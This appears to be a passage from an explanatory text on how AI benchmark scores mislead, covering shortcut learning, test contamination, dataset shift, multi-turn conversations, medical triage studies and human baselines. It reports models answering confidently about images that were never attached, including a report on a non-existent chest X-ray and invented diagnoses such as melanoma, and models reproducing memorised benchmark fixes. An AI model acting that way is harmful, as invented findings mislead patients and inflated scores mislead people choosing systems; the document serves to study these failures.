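Language researchers had run into the same problem with inference datasets, which give a model two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The question has no answer without the first sentence, but in 2018 researchers found that models given only the second chose the right label well above chance. People writing a contradiction often add a word such as "not", so a model can guess the label from that word.

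A half-input test of this kind shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. HANS, a test published in 2019, checks whether a model uses any of three common shortcuts by giving it sentence pairs on which they fail. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" contains every important word of "The actor encouraged the lawyer" but doesn't imply it. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly label the second sentence as implied by the first.

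Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested language models from 2023 on HANS. GPT-4 correctly rejected all the pairs of this first kind, but only 73.5% of pairs in which the second sentence was a run of words taken from the first, such as "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" followed by "The senators contacted the artists".

On those pairs, Meta's LLaMA2-Chat-13B was right in 6.0% of cases. It was right in 99.7% of the matching cases where the second sentence did follow, because it almost always answered that the second sentence followed. Its average of 53% would have looked like ordinary guessing, so a tester has to score the two halves separately. When Yuan and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it scored 56.8% and 52.5% on the two halves. It no longer gave almost always the same answer, but it still did little better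 than chance. Newer models may well do better.

### How to run the check

The same method works for any benchmark in which some part of the input ought to be necessary:

1. Decide which input a person would need to answer, such as the image, the passage or the first sentence.
2. Remove it, leave everything else unchanged and score the model again.
3. Compare the result with chance, which is 20% for five equally likely options and 50% for a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.
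4. Change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and score the model both with and without the missing input.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran all four steps on language models that accept images. On 743 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them. On 1,141 cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, it scored 86.59% with the images and 82.91% without them. The high scores without images are a problem for benchmarks meant to test the reading of medical images, but they are not yet evidence of a shortcut, because many of the cases include a written history and a good doctor could diagnose some patients from that alone.

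Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them. Because random guessing would score 20%, the ratio of these scores, 0.57, overstates how much of its performance remains without the images.

To correct for guessing, suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, its score is k + (1 − k)/5, so k = (score − 0.2)/0.8. For GPT-5, k is 0.58 with the images and 0.22 without them, so the corrected ratio is 0.22/0.58, or 0.38. This ratio is rough, because with 175 questions the score without images has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. But it is still well above zero, the ratio we would expect if the test required the images.

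The fourth step gives some idea of what the model was relying on. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.71% to 32.00%. Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, the score without images fell to 20.00%, which is exactly chance. With images it rose to 90.86%, as expected if the model could see that the new options didn't fit the picture. GPT-5's guesses without images must therefore have depended on the original set of options. The model may have seen the question before, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one, and the results don't show which.

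### Larger tests on newer models

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the removal test to six image and video benchmarks. It reports that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without images. These ratios exaggerate the problem because they are not corrected for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses without them would still score about 50%, keeping 71% of its accuracy without using a shortcut.

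*Mirage* also lists how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, which makes the correction possible. The table applies it to MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert medical questions with five options each, alongside the 175 NEJM questions.

| Model and questions | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NEJM | 66.3% | 37.7% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
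| Gemini 2.5 Pro, NEJM | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with images and lower without them. Its better benchmark score therefore probably reflects better use of the images, although the model may also have declined to answer more often when they were missing. This comparison covers only one pair of models. The newest models in *Mirage* date from late 2025 and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

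In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark did, so earlier exposure to the questions is an unlikely explanation.

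This result is much like the hospital-only ranking that reached an AUC of 0.861. Many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the wording of its questions, so beating radiologists on this benchmark is poor evidence of skill with X-rays. The leading models may not have used the same patterns, since they had not gone through this special training and they scored lower.

How a tester removes the image also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. Benchmark makers often use the first kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some.

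Asadi and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from three benchmarks by deleting every question that at least one of three models got right without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. But if three models guessed independently among five options, luck alone would eliminate 49% of the questions. On one cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the deletion tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues accept that these scores are useful only for comparing the three models with one another. After the deletion, the leading model stayed first on all three benchmarks, but second and third place swapped on two.

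### Memorised answers

Contamination can also act as a shortcut, since a model may remember the answer instead of working it out. Removing part of the input will not always reveal this, because the model may still recall the answer from what remains.

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from 12 public projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and developers began reporting scores on it with most major releases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it that February.

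One problem was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a particular function. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of the flawed problems, it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

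The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the software release that had introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact task wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

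OpenAI gives examples of this but doesn't estimate how many points memorization added. Since the faulty tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, 80.9% could overstate or understate programming skill. Such scores are an especially bad basis for ranking models that are a point or two apart, because one model may have been trained on more of the problems.

Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026), in *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, asked four models to write tests for LevelDB, a public database program, and for part of SAP HANA, a commercial one whose private code no outside developer could have trained on. They planted small faults in each program and counted how many the tests caught. On LevelDB, all four models' tests caught every fault when the models worked from the source code alone, compared with 52.79% for tests written by people. One generated test was nearly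 a copy of a human one. On SAP HANA, the best model's tests caught 10.25% of the faults, or 25.14% when the model also received related files.

The gap is large, but it overstates the effect of memorization. The SAP HANA component has more than three times as many lines as LevelDB, and adding the related files more than doubled the best model's result, so missing information was part of the problem. The perfect scores are also odd, because one model's tests ran only 63% of LevelDB's lines and a test cannot catch a fault in a line it never runs. The SAP HANA result is still more relevant to a company with private code, since only someone working on LevelDB can benefit from what the models have memorized about it.

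### When a shortcut affects users

A shortcut can inflate a score without determining what a model does in use. GPT-5 could have relied on the answer options only when the images were missing, so its ratio of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of its knowledge on those questions came from a shortcut when it had the images.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that GPT-5 did use the images. They took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.33% to 51.67%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and labels, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers, and at most 17% of those could have been right for the new images, so GPT-5 must have changed many of its answers to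 fit the new images.

The pneumonia study contains a similar result. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an inflated test AUC of 0.931. In Indiana its AUC fell to 0.815, but that was still higher than the AUC of either network trained on a single source, so it may have been the best of the three to install. Apart from its shortcut, the COVID-19 network that fell to 0.38 had apparently learned little that worked on new images.

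Finding a shortcut mainly undermines the claim about how accurate the model is. Someone who photographs a mole does not supply five possible diagnoses, so the model loses whatever it gained from the options in the test, and its accuracy could be much lower. Whether it is still accurate enough to be useful depends on how well it reads the photograph.

Sometimes, though, the behaviour behind the shortcut carries over to ordinary use, where an upload can fail or a person can forget to attach the picture. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models answered more than 60% of them as though the image were there, without expressing doubt. GPT-5 wrote a report on a non-existent chest X-ray and found nothing wrong. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro about missing medical images, in prompts that said one image was attached,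 it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This happened less often in the apps that most people use than through the APIs that developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' rates to similar levels. The danger is probably greatest inside another company's product, where software passes the picture to the model and the user cannot tell if it was lost.

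Benchmarks can penalise the safer response. On the 175 questions that needed an image, the older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without one, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, but a patient whose photograph failed to upload would be better off with GPT-4o's refusal than with an answer from GPT-5. Before trusting a system with pictures, anyone can test it by asking about a photograph without attaching one.

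## Comparing the test inputs with what users send

A model that avoids shortcuts can still do worse with the public than on a benchmark, because users' inputs differ from the test inputs. When a chest X-ray system moved to another hospital, it had to process images from new scanners and new patients. Similarly, a chatbot that does well on exam questions has to handle messages with half-finished sentences, missing facts and wrong guesses about what the problem is.

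### Three ways the data can change

Suppose a system predicts whether a patient has flu. Let x be the patient's age and symptoms, and let y be the right answer, flu or no flu. P(x, y) is how often each combination occurs, and we can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the chance that a patient of that age with those symptoms has flu. P(x | y) is the chance that a patient with flu, or one without it, is that age and has those symptoms. Dataset shift changes at least one of these terms, and the three simplest cases have names.

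| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Flu example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | P(x) | P(y \| x) | The clinic gets more elderly patients, but flu is as likely as before at a given age with given symptoms |
| Label shift (frequencies) | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Winter comes and more patients have flu, but flu looks the same as before |
| Concept shift (the relation) | P(y \| x) | P(x), in the pure case | Another virus replaces much of the flu and causes the same symptoms, so fever and cough point to flu less strongly |

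Real changes usually mix these kinds of shift. A new hospital may have older patients, more flu and different diagnostic habits at once. Concept shift also affects a chatbot whenever a drug guideline or a tax threshold changes after its training, because the answer it learned is now wrong.

Label shift changes how far people should trust a system's alarms, even if the system is as good as ever at telling sick people from healthy ones. Suppose a system catches 90% of emergencies and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. In a test set of 1,000 cases with 200 emergencies, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. Among 1,000 members of the public, perhaps 10 have an emergency. The system then raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are right.

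In general, if s is the share of emergencies caught, c the share of other cases cleared and π the share of cases that are emergencies, then

share of alarms that are right = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The AUC would be the same in both settings, so it can't reveal this problem. Benchmark makers have good reason to include many serious cases, because a realistic sample would contain too few to score. They therefore mostly choose the mix of cases themselves, and it may be very different from the mix among users.

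### Whether broad training removes the problem

A language model's varied training might protect it from these shifts. Researchers have studied this idea most closely with CLIP, an OpenAI image-and-text model trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

As the image experiments showed, a model's accuracy on a new test usually follows from its accuracy on the old one. Effective robustness is how far a model beats that prediction:

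ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the old test)

Here β is the curve fitted to ordinary models. Most ordinary models lost about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. An ordinary model with 75% on ImageNet would therefore get about 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get about 69%, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is about 6 points.

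Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from ordinary image models in several ways, including its use of captions, the amount of training data and the variety of the pictures. To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one model on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust. The researchers also ruled out the amount of data, because in earlier experiments training on a random part of a dataset had lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. That left variety as the main cause. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use a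 much wider range of pictures without labelling each one.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned whether CLIP's gain in robustness was as large as it seemed. The ImageNet test resembles the training data of models trained on ImageNet more closely than it resembles CLIP's. This mismatch lowers CLIP's ImageNet score, which in turn lowers its predicted score on the new test and makes that prediction easier to beat.

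Shi and colleagues checked this with CLIP models trained on YFCC, another collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the old test, but less robust when the old test was drawn from YFCC. The researchers therefore predicted each model's new score from both old tests together, and CLIP's advantage diminished. In a similar comparison on small photographs, models trained on ImageNet appeared to have an advantage of 3.9 points, which shrank to 0.6 when the comparison included a test from each training source.

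The two papers are compatible. CLIP lost fewer points on the new pictures, probably because its training data were varied, but this robustness would not carry over to every new input. For language models, this supports the modest claim that broad training helps with requests that resemble something in the training data. A small drop from one benchmark to another is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since both may be equally far from what the model trained on. Repeating Shi and colleagues' correction would require test sets that represent each model's training data, which developers seldom publish. Researchers can, however, give a language model the same task in a different form and compare its performance.

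### When the facts arrive over several messages

Benchmark questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, but users often leave necessary information out of their requests to chatbots. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites a study of public chat logs in which incomplete requests were common, with minor and severe omissions about equally frequent.

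"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" measures how much worse models perform when users spread a task's details over several messages. It splits 600 benchmark tasks into pieces. In one, a school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, then the target, and finally the melting. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting will get three.

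An AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 language models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The next table gives average scores on four of the tasks for two models that Laban and Hayashi tested in more ways.

| How the facts arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
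|---|---|---|
| Original question | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The small drop in the second row shows that rewording the question did little harm. In the last row, GPT-4o had the same complete list by the end as in the second row, yet it scored 14 points lower. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it. When a conversation has gone wrong, it may therefore help users to start a new one and put all the facts in the first message.

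The models had lost little ability but had become much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. A model's score in its best tenth of runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user who has one conversation can't tell whether it is a good run or a bad one.

The simulated user gave exactly one fact at a time, which most people don't do, but GPT-4o did worse even when the task was split into only two pieces. In other ways, the simulation was easier for the model than a real conversation, because it always supplied every fact eventually and stopped as soon as the model got the answer right. Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in real conversations, though real users can also object to a wrong answer, which the simulated user did not do.

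Later experiments found the same problem, but its size varied widely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports lower performance in all five models it tested, with large drops on database queries and small ones on summaries. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on questions that require combining several facts, and let them search a set of documents. Splitting the questions lowered the score by 11.7% on average. The 2025 experiment found a 39% drop, but it used different tasks and scoring, so the smaller drop doesn't show that models improved.

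For anyone choosing between models, it matters more that a moderate lead on a benchmark of complete questions can disappear in conversation. In Handa and Azad's comparison, Llama-3.3-70B led Gemma-4-31B by 5.1 points on complete questions, but the two scored about the same when the questions were split, because Gemma lost only 0.7 points. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points and stayed first.

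*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training recovered 75–100% of the loss on split arithmetic problems in several open models, though the smallest model got worse at complete questions.

All these experiments used simulated users, but *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on patients' opening questions to 59.0 on their first follow-ups, and GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-ups may be harder questions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the conversation. Still, someone who judged GPT-5 by its opening answers would overestimate its answers to follow-ups.

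### When the user does not know which facts matter

The simulated users had a complete problem and revealed it slowly. A real person with a symptom may not know what the problem is, and may leave out the deciding fact because it seems irrelevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a usable description of the case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions, but in a test case the writer has already closed it.

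Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a harmless-looking message. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages show that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers ran each case on three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

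In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the other three, the patient had said only that their chest hurt, and all three models immediately treated this as a possible emergency. When the researchers added an instruction to ask about urgency first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a question.

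Models that asked questions first did not always ask the right ones. In a further set of runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. The patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations about vomiting without the instruction and in none of three with it. The script later disclosed the skipped insulin anyway, and all the models then recognised the danger. A medical benchmark that supplies this fact at the start would therefore have credited them with knowledge that might never have helped the patient.

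This small demonstration used four cases, with one run per condition and no doctors for comparison. The final advice was usually cautious either way. The demonstration shows that the gap exists and that a short instruction can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often patients come to harm.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York were testing its advice on how urgently to seek care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

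They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with test results or other measurements. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a relative's remark that played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle such as lack of transport. That gave 960 responses. The prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter:

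- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

If it would normally ask questions, it had to choose anyway.

Only four of the 60 cases had D as the single correct answer, and they covered just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The headline under-triage figure is 33 of 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of about one in six. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate among the public, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked.

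An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users describe their symptoms less completely than the test did. Both points are reasonable. The experiments on split tasks show that a longer conversation can hurt as well as help.

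In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format directly. In their earlier experiment, five other models answered 17 scenarios that the team had produced. The models scored 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and answered freely, against 63.6% with an exam-style prompt. The difference was much larger in one asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but never when it had to choose a letter.

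A more careful second experiment gave evidence against OpenAI's position, which the first had seemed to support. The team tested six models on the 60 original cases, without the 16 variants. They changed the wording and the answer format separately, and a doctor checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts. Overall accuracy was 81.8% with the exact original prompt and 78.7% with patient-style messages and free answers. It was highest, at 84.4%, with patient-style messages and a single-letter answer.

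The differences were much larger on the four emergencies. The table shows how often each test led to advice to go to the emergency department now. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers to letters, and ranges show where they disagreed.

| Emergency case | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, exact prompt | Six models, original wording, free answer | Six models, patient wording, free answer | Six models, patient wording, one letter |
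|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

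Much of the 50% comes from answers that don't fit the four-letter scale. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. "Today" falls between C and D. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C. When the same models had to pick a letter, they chose D every time.

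The experiment can't establish that the advice was fine and only the scoring was wrong. The models wrote a new response for each format, so the advice itself may have changed. A doctor on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, which is mildly reassuring, though the sample is small. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation fixes poor triage.

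They also did not test ChatGPT Health. The supplement to the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues lists ChatGPT Health's underlying model as GPT-5-mini, whereas the six models included the newer GPT-5.4. The fairest comparison with their 16.7% is ChatGPT Health's result on the same four cases without the variants. It under-triaged one of the four, but the difference means little with so few cases.

In every format, most models did not send the patient with asthma symptoms and no measurements to the emergency department. Either the models share a dangerous error, or the label calling this case an emergency is too strict for someone who can still speak in full sentences. The three doctors in the original study agreed with the label, but the doctor who audited the answers did not, and testing more models or adding more runs can't settle who is right.

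Tests that use other cases find different under-triage rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined 50 responses per model to high-risk respiratory cases and reports under-triage in 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. To interpret any such percentage, a reader needs to know how many distinct emergencies it covers and whether the model could answer in its own words.

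### Adjusting a score for a different mix of users

When a benchmark reports scores by type of case, a reader can partly correct for the difference between the test cases and what users send. To do this, the reader multiplies the score for each type by the share of users expected to have that type of problem, then adds the results. The table shows this calculation for ChatGPT Health on the 30 cases with a single correct answer, using a mix of users invented for illustration.

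| Correct level of care | Share of test cases | Supposed share of users | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 27% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor in weeks | 27% | 25% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor in 24–48 hours | 33% | 14% | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Emergency department | 13% | 1% | 48.4% | 53.1% |
| Overall, test mix | | | 66.2% | 54.6% |
| Overall, supposed user mix | | | 56% | 35% |

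The same system's accuracy falls from 66% to 35% when more users have minor complaints and none have test results to type in. The 66% figure would therefore be a poor forecast for people at home. Most of the extra errors are overcautious, such as sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the system is more dangerous.

This correction works only if accuracy within each type of case stays the same. It can't account for patients who leave out the deciding fact or conversations that go wrong halfway. To measure those effects, evaluators need real messages, which come without an answer key. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of care. The best were right on 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases, and on 10,000 real ones they agreed with an existing triage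 algorithm 56.1% of the time. Because the algorithm may have been wrong in some of the disagreements, the 16-point difference can't be read as a loss of accuracy. To measure accuracy on real cases, someone would have to pay doctors to judge them, and the asthma case shows that doctors may not agree.

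## Checking the human baseline

The doctors who reviewed the asthma case disagreed about the right answer, and human scores on benchmarks vary for similar reasons. To say that a model matches or beats humans, a developer has to reduce many people's work to one number. That number depends on who the people are, how much time they have and how the developer combines their answers. Small differences in it can change whether a model appears to beat humans. Microsoft's speech recogniser, for example, narrowly beat the first human error rate on Switchboard, but not the best transcriber in the more careful re-test.

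### The human score on SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to write more than 100,000 questions and mark the words in the paragraph that answered each one. The researchers then collected at least two more answers to each test question. They advised the workers who gave these answers to complete five questions in two minutes, and told them to select the shortest phrase that answered the question.

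The human score came from treating the second answer to each question as the human's and comparing it with the other answers. It exactly matched at least one of them for 77.0% of questions. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose one worker marks "monsoon trough" and another marks "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so the answers have two and four words and share two. The shared words make up all of the first answer and half of the second, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Exact match gives no credit here, though either phrase would satisfy most readers. The average human F1 was 86.8%.

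According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, most of the mismatches were of this harmless kind, so the 77.0% greatly understates how often a careful reader would find the right answer. Systems also had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of the workers' answers, from which they could learn where workers usually begin and end a phrase. In addition, a system's answer could match any of the workers' answers, while the second worker's could match only the others. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues conclude in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that the method probably underestimated human performance.

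Other estimates of human performance on SQuAD differ widely. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, used a different method and put human F1 at 80.7%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 91.2%, which systems passed in September 2018. An F1 of 85% would be above human level by the first figure but below it by the second.

A later version, SQuAD 2.0, had a better human baseline. Workers had about a minute for each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. Systems passed that human score too, in ten months. The earlier version's weak baseline therefore only partly explains why SQuAD scores made systems look better at reading than they were.

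### One annotator or a majority vote

The way researchers combine answers can decide who wins. In this invented example, three people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y | |
| Ana | N | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 70% |
| Ben | Y | N | N | N | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 70% |
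| Chloe | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | 70% |
| Majority | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 90% |

A model that scores 80% does better than each of these people but worse than their majority vote, because the vote removes mistakes that only one person makes. If each person is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three people who are each right 80% of the time would therefore have a majority that is right about 90% of the time. The individual score is the right comparison for somebody who would otherwise ask one person, and the majority score is the right comparison for somebody who would otherwise ask a panel.

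Voting can't fix question 10, which all three people got "wrong". Sometimes the answer key is at fault. Declerck and colleagues found such errors in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of them. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader loses a mark on this question, while a system may match the key by picking up a pattern in the training answers.

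A human baseline can also rest on too few questions. On BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, humans scored 89.0% and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. But the humans answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Their score has a standard error of roughly √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance. Pay also varied across the tasks, from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores, though they did not test this.

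### The claim of parity in translation

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese. The best system averaged 69.0 and the new professional translations 68.5, a statistical tie. An older set of human translations, which came with the benchmark, averaged only 62.1, clearly below the system.

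As precautions, the researchers repeated the ratings on different samples, planted bad translations to catch inattentive raters, and released their data. Their definition still had a weakness, because parity is easier to reach when raters overlook real differences.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used the released translations to test whether context would change the verdict. They hired professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions of either a single sentence or a whole article. Those judging accuracy also saw the Chinese text, while those judging fluency saw only the English.

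| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine versions when they judged the accuracy of single sentences. They preferred the human version when they had the whole article, where some mistakes become obvious. In one article, the system gave the same app three names that might each pass in a single sentence: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

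In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another problem. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Raters who could also read the neighbouring sentences ranked the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations for sentences first written in Chinese, but the difference was not significant for the rest. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found that the crowd workers, too, had rated the human translations higher for sentences first written in Chinese.

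The raters' expertise made a difference too. Two professional translators favoured the human version more strongly than three bilingual language researchers did, but five raters are too few to show how much expertise matters.

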